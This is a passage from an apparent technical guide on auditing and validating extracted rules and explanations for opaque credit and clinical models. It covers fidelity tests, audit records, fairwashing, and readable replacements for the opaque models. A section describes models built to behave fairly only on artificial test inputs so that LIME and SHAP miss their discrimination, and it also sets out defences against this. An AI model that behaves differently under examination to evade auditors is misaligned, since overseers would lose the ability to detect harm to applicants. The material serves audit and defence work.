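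The team should score the first and third tasks twice, once against the rules and once against the model. For example, suppose the rule is "approve if x1 exceeds 0.5" and an applicant is at (0.4, 0.6). A reader who applies the rule will say that raising x1 to 0.45 is not enough, although the model would then approve her. The reader has used the rule correctly, but the rule doesn't match the model, so rewording it would not help.

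For tasks with ten yes/no answers, eight correct is a workable pass mark. Someone who guesses will reach it 5.5% of the time, and someone who is right about 95% of cases will reach it 99% of the time. To be 95% confident that at least 80% of similar readers would pass, the team needs to test 14 readers with no failures, 22 with at most one, or 30 with at most two. It should set the number of readers in advance, because adding readers until the result looks good would invalidate the calculation.

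A hospital with five suitable specialists can't reach these numbers, but it can still look for faults. If 30% of specialists would misunderstand a rule in some way, there is an 83% chance that at least one of the five will.

An explanation may make readers worse at spotting errors, so the team should compare their performance with and without it rather than rely only on a fixed pass mark. Each reader should judge some cases with the explanation and others without, in random order. The team should count separately how often each reader accepts a wrong decision and how often she overrides a right one. If readers accept more wrong decisions with the explanation, the team should hold it back even if they found it clear. A small test will detect only large effects. With two separate groups and one answer per reader, the team needs about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting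 a rise in wrong acceptances from 50% to 70%.

What to change depends on which task readers fail:

- If they can't predict outputs, the team can remove invented concepts, replace "else if" lists with independent rules, or try a table. Shortening the rules may help too, but a smaller tree usually matches the model less often.
- If they accept wrong decisions, it can ask staff to record their own judgement first, flag unusual cases, and keep the details hidden until someone asks for them.
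- If they can't tell what would change a result, it can query the model and state a change that works, instead of expecting readers to derive one.
- If they can't find a false entry, it can print the applicant's own values beside the conditions they met or missed.

Rewording an explanation won't help if it answers the wrong question. Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, argue that this is a common cause of failure because users often don't know which technique fits what they want to find out. They propose having a language model choose the technique based on the user's question, but they have not tested whether this works better. A lender that gets only a few standard questions can choose the technique for each in advance.

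After any change to the rules, the analyst has to measure fidelity again. The team also needs new readers for the second test, because the first group has already practised.

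## Auditing the rules and what validation costs

A lender's analysts can test their rules before release. An auditor usually arrives later, sometimes because of a complaint, and should not have to take the analysts' results on trust. Suppose the applicant at (0.4, 0.6) disputes her refusal eight months afterwards, when the lender has already retrained its model twice. To judge the reason she received, an auditor has to be able to:

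- rerun the extraction and obtain the same rules;
- find the inputs, the model version and the rule behind her refusal;
- test the parts of the explanation separately, to locate any fault;
- see how the model and the rules have changed since.

*A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li et al., 2026) divides auditing into verification, traceability and correction. Verification here means proving that a property holds for every possible input. This is easy for a short rule set but proves little about the model. The rule "approve if x1 exceeds 0.5" approves every applicant with x1 above 0.5, yet the example scorer refuses one in six of them. Correction has a similar limit. If an auditor finds a discriminatory rule and the lender deletes it, the model still discriminates and the remaining rules explain it less faithfully.

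The AI Act, the GDPR and Regulation B set no minimum fidelity for explanations, so Guo and colleagues overstate the law when they call approximate explanations legally insufficient in high-stakes settings.

### Records

Stan and colleagues provide a checklist that links legal duties to the evidence a firm should keep. For the AI Act's duty to inform deployers, the evidence includes model and data versions, the time of extraction, fidelity and coverage, the scope of the explanation, and a link from each decision to its rule. It also includes a hash of the dataset, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. For event logs, they add the branch each case followed, a retention schedule and the name of whoever signed off the record. For US credit refusals, they add the stored reasons and score factors.

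These records identify the rules that applied to a decision, but an auditor needs more to reproduce them. The table combines the checklist with these additional items.

| Record | Use in an audit |
|---|---|
| Model version, data version and a hash of each | Confirm that the auditor has the right model and cases |
| Sampling method, random seed, settings and software version | Rerun the extraction |
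| Extraction sample with the model's outputs | Rerun it even if the old model is no longer available |
| Time of extraction and who approved the rules | Show that the rules existed before the dispute |
| Fidelity and coverage, overall and by group | Compare with the auditor's own measurements |
| Each decision's inputs, outputs, rule and reasons sent | Trace a past decision |
| Differences from the previous rules | See what an update changed |

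The lender has to keep the data as well as its hash, because a hash can show that a file is intact but can't restore a lost one. The log should also record both the model's output and the rules' output for each decision. Otherwise an auditor may not notice that the rules would have approved an applicant whom the model refused.

Rerunning the extraction with the recorded seed should give identical rules. The auditor should then try several new seeds, because a lender could have tried many and recorded the one whose rules it liked best.

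### Testing the parts separately

An auditor can check a surrogate tree one leaf at a time, comparing the tree's output with the model's for the applicants who reach that leaf, then accepting or rejecting its rule separately. For a tree with 40 leaves, showing at least 95% fidelity in every leaf would take 59 cases per leaf without a disagreement, or 2,360 in total. Rare leaves may not have 59 real applicants. The branches also share their upper splits, so one badly placed threshold near the top can affect many rules. Because a branch does not correspond to any component of the network, finding a faulty branch tells the auditor where the explanation fails but not which part of the model to repair.

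Rules over concepts are easier to audit in parts. Specialists can test the concept predictors while analysts test the rules, although the auditor still needs an end-to-end test because errors can combine. When the hospital retrains the network, the activations change, so it must also retrain its probes. It can reuse the dermatologists' labels because they describe the photographs and remain valid as long as the concept definitions do.

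An auditor cannot approve attributions one at a time. SHAP and integrated gradients fix the sum of the attributions, so changing one means changing at least one other. LIME does not fix the sum, but it fits all its weights together. The auditor can recompute the attributions from the recorded settings, check their sum where the method fixes it, and alter a feature to see whether the score changes. Most of this work must be repeated for the next applicant.

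| Family | What an auditor can test alone | Minimum access | What remains usable after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate tree | Each branch, but not the splits it shares | Queries | The test cases, with new model outputs |
| Concept rules | Each concept predictor, then the rules | Activations | Concept labels |
| Attributions | The calculation and single-feature effects | Queries for SHAP and LIME, gradients for integrated gradients | The choice of baseline, if still justified |

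Mestre and colleagues rate rule extraction 5 out of 5 for both auditability and traceability. They give SHAP 3 for auditability and 4 for traceability, and LIME 2 and 3. The order is plausible, but they based the ratings on the literature and did not observe any audits.

### What an auditor misses without access to internals

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for an audit because it provides evidence about the particular system under review. It also describes query results as guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. This is true only if the interface runs the same model as the live system and treats the auditor like any other user. The auditor can check by resubmitting logged applications and comparing the outputs with the recorded ones. If 299 randomly chosen applications all match, the auditor can be 95% confident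 that at least 99% of the logged decisions would match.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that querying a system is not enough, partly because an auditor who sees only final outputs cannot study the system's components separately. A lender might, for example, automatically refuse anyone with a recent bankruptcy before the scorer runs. Rules extracted from the whole system would then attribute this policy to the scorer. The results also depend on which inputs the auditor thinks to try, so the auditor can miss rare failures. A developer who knows the tests can also fix the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

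Casper and colleagues draw largely on research into generative models and attacks on AI systems. They give good reasons to want more access but do not measure how many faulty credit rules a query-only audit would miss.

Access to weights would not be enough either, because it does not include the training data, code or documentation. Casper and colleagues call access to these "outside-the-box" access. This may be more useful than access to the weights for auditing extracted rules, because the seed, the sampling method and any discarded rule sets are in the lender's files, not in the network.

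Vendors may resist both kinds of access. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that some jurisdictions require independent validation, but vendors may be reluctant to explain how their models work or were trained. Casper and colleagues describe a compromise in which the auditor can run any analysis on the system but cannot copy its weights. This would let a bank's auditor test concept probes or compute integrated gradients on a vendor's network.

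### How a firm can choose flattering rules

Many different rule sets can match a model about equally well, so a firm can choose the one that makes the model look best. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, tested how much difference this choice can make, using one random forest trained to predict high incomes from census data and another trained to predict reoffending from criminal records. For each forest, an algorithm generated up to 600 short rule lists and scored each on its length, its agreement with the forest, and the gap between two groups in how often they received a given output. The researchers then picked the list that agreed most with the forest among those with at most half the forest's gap.

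| Prediction | Gap in the model | Gap in the chosen rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, by gender | 13 points | 5.8 points | 90.8% |
| Reoffending, by race | 17 points | 8.0 points | 74.8% |

A fidelity of 74.8% would make a careful auditor suspicious, but 90.8% is ordinary for a surrogate built in good faith. A tool that measures feature influence ranked gender second in the income forest and last in the chosen rules.

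The researchers also produced separate explanations for individuals. For every woman the income model had rejected, they found a rule list that gave the same output as the model and showed no gap among people similar to her. A firm that answers complaints one at a time could therefore give each complainant an explanation that makes an unfair model look fair.

*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2021) repeated the work with more models and datasets. Surrogates with less than half the model's gap had a fidelity above 92% on the income data, 96% on bank marketing, 81% on reoffending and 90% on credit default. These surrogates were weighted sums rather than rules. The credit result is less alarming because the models' own gaps were at most 4 points. On reoffending, the models' gaps ranged from 14 to 31 points, so the surrogates hid much more.

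Rules can have high fidelity and still hide a gap between groups in the model's approval rates. Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 50% of women. For every 100 men, the rules refuse five whom the model approves, and for every 100 women, they approve five whom it refuses. The rules then approve 55% of each group, which hides the gap, even though their fidelity is 95% for both men and women.

### Models that behave differently under examination

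A dishonest firm can also change the model instead of the explanation. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that decided realistic cases purely by race or gender but applied a harmless rule to inputs that looked artificial. LIME and SHAP rely heavily on artificial inputs, so they mostly described the harmless rule. The researchers tested this on records of 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 communities and 1,000 loan applicants, and report that neither method identified race or gender as an important feature for any test case.

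The attack works because the altered inputs are easy to distinguish from real applications. It might also work against a surrogate tree that relies on unrealistic samples, such as TREPAN's, although Slack and colleagues tested only LIME and SHAP. The attack would be harder to carry out against a tree extracted from real applications, because the model has to discriminate on those for its bias to have any effect.

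### Defences against manipulation

The most direct defence is to measure discrimination in the model's decisions rather than in its explanation. Logged decisions show how often the lender approved men and women. Those figures stay the same even if the extracted rules make the model look fairer than it is, or if the model recognises artificial inputs and treats them differently. The auditor should draw the sample directly from the complete logs, since a sample supplied by the lender could leave out unfavourable cases.

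Measuring fidelity separately for each group detects some rules that make a model look fairer than it is. Suppose women make up 20% of applicants, and for 10% of women the rules approve an application the model refused. If the rules match the model for every man, overall fidelity is 98%, but fidelity among women is 90%. These figures would not reveal a problem if the rules matched the model for 95% of each group, even if all the errors favoured women and disadvantaged men. To detect that pattern, the auditor has to count wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately for each group, and then find out what explains it.

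Testing the rules on people the firm did not use to build them can miss manipulation. Aïvodji and colleagues found that most of their manipulated surrogates did almost as well on new people, so only a minority would stand out. They suggest that unusually low fidelity in some subgroups might reveal manipulation, but they did not test this.

Researchers have tested a way to measure the risk that a firm will choose a surrogate that makes its model look fairer than it is. The auditor searches for the surrogate with the smallest fairness gap among those above a set level of fidelity. If that gap is nearly the same as the model's, the firm had little room to make the model look fairer. If it is close to zero, a faithful surrogate is almost no evidence of whether the model is fair. The possible gaps covered a wider range on the income data than on the reoffending data. The search needs only query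 access, but it can't prove that a particular firm chose its rules dishonestly.

If the lender fixes its extraction method before any dispute and logs every rule set it generates, the auditor can ask why it released one and discarded the others. The auditor can also check for hidden use of a protected characteristic by changing only that characteristic in real applications and rerunning the model. The altered applications still look realistic, so they would probably be harder for a model to detect as tests.

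### Re-extraction after retraining

Suppose retraining swaps the example scorer's weights, so that it approves an applicant if 0.4 × x1 + 0.6 × x2 exceeds 0.5. The applicant at (0.4, 0.6) would now score 0.52 and pass. The old rule "approve if x1 exceeds 0.5" would still refuse her, and its fidelity would fall from 83.3% to 66.7%. The lender needs new rules for new decisions, but it must also keep the old ones because they explain her earlier refusal.

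After a smaller update, the old rules may still have high fidelity, but this is weak evidence that they describe the new model. In one of Aïvodji and colleagues' 2021 tests, a surrogate built for a neural network matched it in 95% of cases, and it matched three other kinds of model in 93% to 95% of cases. A lender should therefore extract new rules after each retraining, even if the old ones pass the fidelity test.

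Rules extracted after a model update may differ from the old ones only because extraction is unstable. To measure this instability, the analyst can extract rules twice from the old model and compare the two sets using the Dice index. If those sets have an index of 0.80 and the old and new rules have an index of 0.78, the analyst can learn almost nothing about the update from the changed rules. An index of 0.50 between the old and new rules would suggest a real change. The analyst should also run both models on the same applicants and check that the new rules account for the decisions that changed.

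Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that existing guidelines do not make clear what counts as a change to an AI model, and some models update automatically as new data arrive. A lender can rescore a fixed set of several thousand applications after every update and re-extract the rules if any score changes. Rules can also become outdated when the mix of applicants changes, even if the model does not. Stan and colleagues recommend re-extracting rules on a schedule and setting an alarm for falling fidelity.

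### The cost of computing

Computing time is usually the smaller part of validation cost. For the European bank's fraud system, Mestre and colleagues estimate that SHAP takes under 50 milliseconds per transaction and LIME about 80. They base these estimates on typical run times, not measurements on the bank's system. Explaining all 4.2 million daily transactions at 50 milliseconds each would take about 58 processor-hours, while explaining only the 3,900 or so that the system flags would take just over three minutes.

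Rule extraction is too slow to run during a transaction, so Mestre and colleagues recommend running it offline once a week. An offline run need not take long, since surrogate trees and ECLAIRE each took less than an hour on every dataset in Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' experiments.

Mestre and colleagues also calculate each technique's resource cost as 1 divided by their rating of its computational efficiency. This figure leaves out the hours people spend checking explanations, so a firm has to estimate those itself.

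### A model of labour costs

A simple model is

total hours = set-up hours + hours per release × number of releases.

The following inputs are invented, and a firm should replace them with its own:

- a tree with 40 rules, each taking 10 minutes to review, costs 6.7 hours a release;
- 12 concepts with 500 labels each, at 30 seconds a label, cost 50 hours once and then 5 hours a release for fresh labels;
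- 200 attribution cases, each taking 6 minutes to review, cost 20 hours a release.

| Releases | Tree | Concepts | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 hours | 55 hours | 20 hours |
| 4 | 26.7 hours | 70 hours | 80 hours |
| 12 | 80 hours | 110 hours | 240 hours |
| 30 | 200 hours | 200 hours | 600 hours |
| 52 | 347 hours | 310 hours | 1,040 hours |

Concepts take 1.67 fewer hours per release than the tree, so they make up their 50 hours of set-up after 30 releases. Their total hours fall below those of attributions at the fourth release. Thirty quarterly releases take seven and a half years, by which time the lender may well have replaced the model, but the weekly extraction that Mestre and colleagues recommend shortens this to about seven months.

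The break-even point is sensitive to review time and hourly rates. The concept figure excludes the time needed to review the rules. Ten rules at 10 minutes each would raise it to 6.7 hours a release, the same as the tree, and the hospital would never recover the set-up cost. Nor would it recover that cost if the specialists who label concepts cost a third more per hour than the analysts who review trees.

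Stability also affects how long a tree takes to validate, because a reviewer may need to check only the rules that have changed. If 10 of the 40 rules change, the review takes 1.7 hours, and concepts never take less total time than the tree. In Bastani and colleagues' diabetes forest, about a third of the splits changed between extractions. If each condition had a two-thirds chance of staying the same, independently of the others, about 32 of 40 four-condition rules would change. Each review after the first release would then take 5.3 hours, and the total time for concepts would match the tree's after about 146 releases.

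The hours spent on validation also yield different amounts of evidence. Five hours of labelling gives 50 fresh examples per concept, so a measured accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about 8 points. A sample of that size would probably reveal a fall from 92% to 70% after a change of cameras, but not a fall from 92% to 88%. If a reviewer who can recognise faulty attributions checks 200 chosen at random and finds no faults, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of all attributions are faulty.

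## When to replace the model instead of explaining it

Extracting, testing and auditing rules is worth the effort only if an organisation has a good reason to keep a model that nobody can read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that organisations making high-stakes decisions usually have no such reason and should use a readable model instead.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that if a surrogate always agreed with the model, the organisation could use the surrogate instead. If the surrogate agrees in only 90% of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong, and people who can't tell which ones are wrong can't trust any of them.

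Rudin also objects that a surrogate may match the model's predictions but use different features. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica approximated its scores with a weighted sum that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks it may depend only on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment produced the opposite error, because their rules left out race, which the model used.

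The last premise is that an equally accurate readable model usually exists, at least for tables of meaningful features. Rudin cites a list of three rules whose error rates in Broward County, Florida, were similar to those of COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. COMPAS needs over 130 inputs. If clerks enter 1% of answers wrongly, 73% of questionnaires with 130 answers will contain an error, compared with 3% of those with three.

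COMPAS is a fairly weak baseline, because experts designed it without a machine-learning algorithm. But Rudin cites other studies in which readable methods predicted reoffending about as well as standard machine-learning methods.

### How well the dilemma holds

Replacing a model with an exact surrogate is useful only if people can read the surrogate. Lal and Mithal needed 12,802 rules to describe one small network exactly, and a lender would gain nothing by replacing the network with those rules.

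Rules can also be exact without covering every case. For the example scorer, "approve if x1 exceeds five sixths" and "refuse if x1 is below one sixth" are always right. Together they cover a third of applicants, so the lender still needs the scorer for the rest.

The other half of the dilemma is weaker for a lender that can run both the model and the surrogate, because the lender can catch every disagreement before it sends a reason. Rudin's point about features is the more serious objection, since comparing outputs can't detect when the surrogate uses different features from the model.

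Rudin's argument is weakest when the rules serve only as documentation and the file includes how often their predictions differ from the model's. Even then, a supervisor could still draw a false conclusion from them about the role of race or income. Rudin suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions", which suits any rules whose internal fidelity the firm has not tested.

### What readable models give up in accuracy

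The most detailed recent medical evidence comes from *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026). They trained ten types of model on survey answers from 442,067 Americans to identify those who had ever had a heart attack. Their readable model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up one curve for each feature and the joint effects of some pairs of features. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random person who had a heart attack above a random person who had not.

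| Model | AUROC with 37 features |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8405 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.8430 |
| XGBoost (tree ensemble) | 0.8430 |
| TabICL (pretrained network, the best of the ten) | 0.8440 |

The choice of features mattered far more than the choice of model. Every model scored about 0.05 higher when given two extra features that mostly reflect an existing heart diagnosis, such as a previous diagnosis of angina. That increase is roughly 50 times the gap between the readable model and the best one.

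The curves also helped the researchers reduce a gap in detection between women and men. At the chosen threshold, the readable model detected 75.4% of women's heart attacks and 89.0% of men's, and XGBoost had almost the same gap. The researchers could see that sex affected the score through its combinations with age, general health and smoking, and they edited the model to reduce the gap from about 13 points to 1. However, separate thresholds for men and women worked equally well and don't require a readable model.

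These results are for self-reported past heart attacks, so they do not show how well any of the models would predict future ones. A model with dozens of curves is also much harder to understand than three rules. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) finds no general trade-off between accuracy and readability, but accepts that very small models almost always lose some accuracy.

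Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 readable methods on 216 real datasets. On the 79 classification datasets, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics did not predict which would do best, so a lender has to try several. Methods that search for very compact models took much longer to train. The benchmark compares readable methods only with each other, so it does not measure what they lose against opaque ones. On that question, Billa and colleagues cite work by Kruschel and colleagues, which they consider strong evidence against a general trade-off.

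Other researchers still treat opaque models as the benchmark to beat. *XNNTab* (2025) describes gradient-boosted trees as state of the art on tabular data, although the comparison it mentions is with standard neural networks.

*A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* reports the view of "leading scholars" that opaque models are probably no more accurate than interpretable ones on the structured data most lenders use. Consistent with this view, a few rules learned directly from the outcomes in Hemker and colleagues' home-equity data did about as well as the neural network.

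Making a neural network itself readable has proved harder. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, forces a network's weights to −1, 0 or 1 so that the network can be read as a logical formula. Across six datasets, he obtained only one formula that needed no approximation. That formula was right in 97.2% of cases, but the problem was artificial. A formula for heart disease was right for 85% of 61 patients, but Leandro had chosen it as an illustration. His networks averaged 57% to 61% on that task, no better than calling every patient healthy.

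### Why one dataset can support many good models

The statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many different models that predict about equally well. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) traces it partly to noise, or chance in the outcomes. Of two loan applicants with identical files, one may repay and the other default, so no model can predict every case, and a limited sample can't separate the best model from many others that are nearly as good. Noise also leads analysts to choose simpler kinds of model, because complex ones fit the chance variation. Among simpler models, a larger share come close to the best accuracy. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) adds a geometric argument that a large enough set of good models is likely to contain some that are simpler still.

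The example scorer shows how much noise can help. Suppose each applicant's score is also her probability of repaying, so the applicant at (0.4, 0.6) has a 48% chance. A decision is right if the lender approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would not.

| Decision rule | Agreement with the scorer | Decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer | 100% | 67.2% |
| Eight-leaf tree | 95.8% | 67.1% |
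| Two-leaf tree | 83.3% | 65.0% |

The eight-leaf tree disagrees with the scorer on one applicant in 24, but replacing the scorer with the tree would lower accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points. Most of the disagreements involve applicants whose chance of repaying is close to 50%, so either decision is nearly as likely to be right.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* makes an exception to its case for simple models when a complicated function produces the outcomes without noise. A surrogate has to fit outcomes of this kind, because a network normally gives the same output each time for the same input. A lender may therefore find it easier to build a readable model that predicts repayment than a readable copy of its network.

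Equally accurate models can make different decisions about the same person. If the lender switched to the two-leaf tree, one applicant in six would get the opposite decision. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) points out that an explanation of one good model reflects only one of many plausible accounts of the data. The lender would therefore be wrong to treat any one model's reasons as facts about borrowers.

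### Images, rebuilding costs and vendors

Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks currently have an advantage on images, text and sound, where a single pixel or word means little. They argue that networks can be made partly readable without losing accuracy, for instance by comparing parts of an image with known examples. However, the successes they cite are in computer vision, and results vary even there. In Kazhdan and colleagues' test on bird images, the concept bottleneck model was clearly less accurate than the ordinary network.

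Replacing a model costs money even when the new one is equally accurate. Rudin acknowledges that finding a good readable model can be computationally hard and takes expert knowledge, and that many organisations lack analysts trained to do it. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* adds that existing investment and low effort favour keeping opaque models. A hospital that replaces its model may also need a new approval, and a lender that replaces an older scorer might bring its scoring under the AI Act's high-risk duties.

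Rudin weighs this against the cost of keeping a flawed model and the benefit of finding errors while building a readable one. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but understanding the models and correcting the data improved the results significantly further.

A bank can't rebuild a vendor's model, and the vendor may lose income if it publishes a model simple enough to copy. Rudin believes that the recidivism model COMPAS would be readable if its owner disclosed it, so the obstacle can be commercial rather than technical. The bank can still train a readable model on its own customers' outcomes. It needs only the vendor's scores to compare the two models.

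Some supervisors may accept less explanation in return for better performance. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that banning better-performing opaque models could make banks worse at managing their risks. They propose a waiver for clearly better models, but in high-impact uses a bank would have to be ready to stop the model quickly if it found serious faults. Rudin proposes banning opaque models in certain high-stakes decisions where a readable model performs equally well. As a milder alternative, she proposes requiring firms to report how accurate readable methods are. Both positions depend on comparing the performance of opaque and readable models, and neither supports an opaque model with no advantage. They differ over opaque models that are clearly better, and Rudin writes that she has yet to find a high-stakes use that needs one.

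### Putting the extracted rules into service

A firm can also retire the original model and let the extracted rules make the decisions. Accuracy on new cases then matters instead of fidelity to the model, as Zhou argued. For patients with extreme values, the NeuroRule rules were more accurate than the network they came from. That difference made them suspect as an explanation of the network, but they would be an improvement as its replacement.

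With at most four rules, Bonasera and Carrizosa's method correctly classified 69% of cases in a credit dataset of 9,871 records, and SIRUS 71%. Bonasera and Carrizosa do not report the original forest's accuracy on these data, so we don't know how much accuracy would be lost by replacing it with rules. Rules that Hemker and colleagues learned directly from data were 70.6% accurate on what appears to be a slightly larger version of the same dataset. A lender should therefore try learning rules directly before training a network or forest to extract them from.

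While the forest is in service, it can decide new applications that no rule matches. After retiring it, a lender would do better to send such applications to a loan officer.

Hospitals already use rules in this way. *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance* describes if-then rules for children with abdominal injuries, limited to fewer than ten steps so that clinicians can apply them in real time.

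Once the rules make the decisions, the firm no longer has to test their fidelity or extract them again when the old model changes. The rule an applicant met or failed is the actual reason for her result. The firm must instead test the rules as it would any decision system, for accuracy on recent outcomes, error rates by group and changes over time. It still has to check that readers understand them.

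The 2026 US guidance on model risk excludes deterministic rule-based processes. This exclusion would cover a bank's policy of refusing applicants under 18, but probably not rules extracted statistically from a credit model. The bank could argue that three rules ending in "approve" or "refuse" don't meet either part of the OCC bulletin's definition of a model as a "complex" method that produces "quantitative estimates". Whether the exclusion applies makes little difference, since the guidance is not enforceable and Regulation B applies either way.

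### A decision test

The firm should first measure the accuracy gap between the opaque model and readable alternatives. It should train several readable models on the same data and features as the opaque one, and decide in advance how large a loss it would accept. Bin Tareaf and colleagues set their limit at 0.005 AUROC. Measuring a small gap takes a large sample. If two models decide differently for 8% of applicants, a test on 2,000 cases measures the difference in accuracy to within about 1.2 percentage points, and narrowing that to 0.5 points takes about 12,300 cases. A lender can usually measure the gap only among the applicants it approved.

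The firm then weighs the accuracy it would lose by replacing the model against the harm of wrong explanations. For 10,000 applicants, a loss of 0.5 percentage points means 50 more wrong decisions. Keeping the opaque model avoids those errors but gives an unknown number of applicants false reasons, even if the lender catches every case where the rules and the model disagree. Replacing the model may still be better in credit, where the law requires a true reason for each refusal. In cancer screening, missing 50 more patients would usually be worse than giving imperfect reasons.

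What the firm can do about the result depends on who controls the model.

| Accuracy gap | Harm of a wrong explanation | If the firm controls the model | If a vendor controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the limit | High | Replace it | Ask for a readable version, or switch to the firm's own |
| Within the limit | Low | Replace it at the next planned rebuild | Compare readable products when the contract ends |
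| Above the limit | High | Keep it only if the firm can check each reason against the model | Keep it only if the contract allows those checks |
| Above the limit | Low | Keep it and document it with a surrogate | Keep it and document it from queries |

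## Weighing the criteria and choosing a technique

No technique does best on every criterion, so an organisation that keeps an opaque model has to decide which criteria matter most. In 2026, two groups of researchers published scoring methods that rate techniques on several properties, combine the ratings into one number and rank the techniques by it. The rankings are less precise than they look, because a small change in a rating or a weight can reorder them.

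### Scoring techniques against the AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues rate ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties. They first asked ChatGPT for estimates, then reviewed the literature and changed every score it had proposed. The ratings only compare the ten methods with each other, so a 4 has no meaning outside that group.

For each article of the AI Act, the method uses only the properties that the article requires, sorted into faithfulness, robustness and complexity. The score for a category is

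w = Σ(λ × rating/5) / Σλ,

where λ is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for one that the article partly requires. The overall score is the plain average of the categories. Before any scoring, a filter removes methods with the wrong scope or timing. LIME explains only single decisions, for example, so it is not eligible under Article 11, which concerns the whole model.

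Every property that Article 11 requires is mandatory, so λ cancels out and the calculation is short.

| Category | Properties rated | SHAP | RuleSHAP | Surrogate tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Names only features that matter; omits none that matter; completeness | (5 + 5 + 3)/15 = 0.87 | (4 + 4 + 4)/15 = 0.80 | (2 + 3 + 3)/15 = 0.53 |
| Robustness | Stability; resistance to manipulation | (4 + 4)/10 = 0.80 | (3 + 3)/10 = 0.60 | (1 + 2)/10 = 0.30 |
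| Complexity | Level of detail | 3/5 = 0.60 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 5/5 = 1.00 |
| Average | | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

The tree ranks last of the six methods that pass the filter. Sovrano and colleagues tested their rankings by varying λ by up to 0.2, and the order never changed. Under Article 11, however, λ does not affect faithfulness or robustness, and they did not vary the ratings or the equal weights of the three categories.

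If RuleSHAP's stability rating rose from 3 to 4, it would overtake SHAP with a score of 0.77. It would also overtake SHAP if complexity counted for slightly more than 40% of the total instead of a third. Sovrano devised RuleSHAP, so an outside group might have rated it higher or lower.

The stability ratings for SHAP and the tree are also based on different tests. SHAP gets a 4 because its attributions are usually stable for a fixed model and input, while the tree gets a 1 because small changes in the data can produce a different tree. But a finished tree also gives the same path every time for a fixed input. If its stability were rated 4, like SHAP's, the tree would score 0.71 overall and move from last place to third.

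An average also lets a strength offset a serious fault. Suppose a method had top ratings on everything except stability, where it had the lowest. It would score 0.87 under Article 11, well ahead of SHAP, even if it produced different rules every time the analyst ran it. Sovrano and colleagues themselves warn that a high score does not prove compliance.

### Scoring techniques for compliance staff, users and developers

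Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026), in *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space*, set out a method that they also used for the bank fraud system described earlier. They rate each technique from 1 to 5 on seven properties and combine these into scores for three groups of people:

- compliance = 0.6 × auditability + 0.4 × traceability;
- users = 0.6 × comprehensibility + 0.4 × actionability, meaning how well an explanation shows what to do next;
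- developers = 0.5 × fidelity + 0.4 × ease of debugging + 0.1 × efficiency.

They then multiply the scores by factors that depend on how far the system replaces human decisions, cap each result at 5, and combine the three into a single utility. In the fraud case, they also divide the utility by resource cost, which they define as 1 divided by the efficiency rating.

| | Rule extraction | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
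| Compliance, before adjustment | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Users, before adjustment | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Developers, before adjustment | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| Utility | 3.90 | 3.82 |
| Efficiency rating | 2 | 4 |
| Utility divided by cost | 7.8 | 15.3 |

Rule extraction has a slightly higher utility than SHAP but falls to last place when utility is divided by 1/efficiency. This is the same as multiplying by efficiency, so a two-point difference in the efficiency rating doubles SHAP's result relative to rule extraction's, while their utilities differ by only 2%. The ratings are also ordinal, so a 4 means more efficient than a 2, not twice as efficient.

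The efficiency rating of 2 hardly matters if rule extraction runs offline, as Mestre and colleagues recommend. If the rating rose to 4 for that reason, the utility would rise to about 3.95 because efficiency also counts towards the developer score. The ratio would then be about 15.8, putting rule extraction ahead of SHAP. With a rating of 3, the ratio would be about 11.8, still behind SHAP. Mestre and colleagues suggest replacing the efficiency part of the score with a simple test of whether a technique is fast enough for online or offline use.

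The cap at 5 also has an odd effect in a second case, a city's system for allocating public services. There they multiply compliance scores by 1.1 because oversight matters more. SHAP's score rises from 3.4 to 3.74, but rule extraction already has the maximum, so its lead on compliance shrinks from 1.6 points to 1.26 even though the multiplier is meant to give compliance more weight.

### What the scores leave out

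The two papers find different weaknesses in trees and rules, and each ranking depends partly on which properties its authors chose to rate. Sovrano and colleagues give trees their lowest rating for stability, which Mestre and colleagues do not rate. Mestre and colleagues mark rule extraction down for actionability and efficiency, which are not among Sovrano and colleagues' properties.

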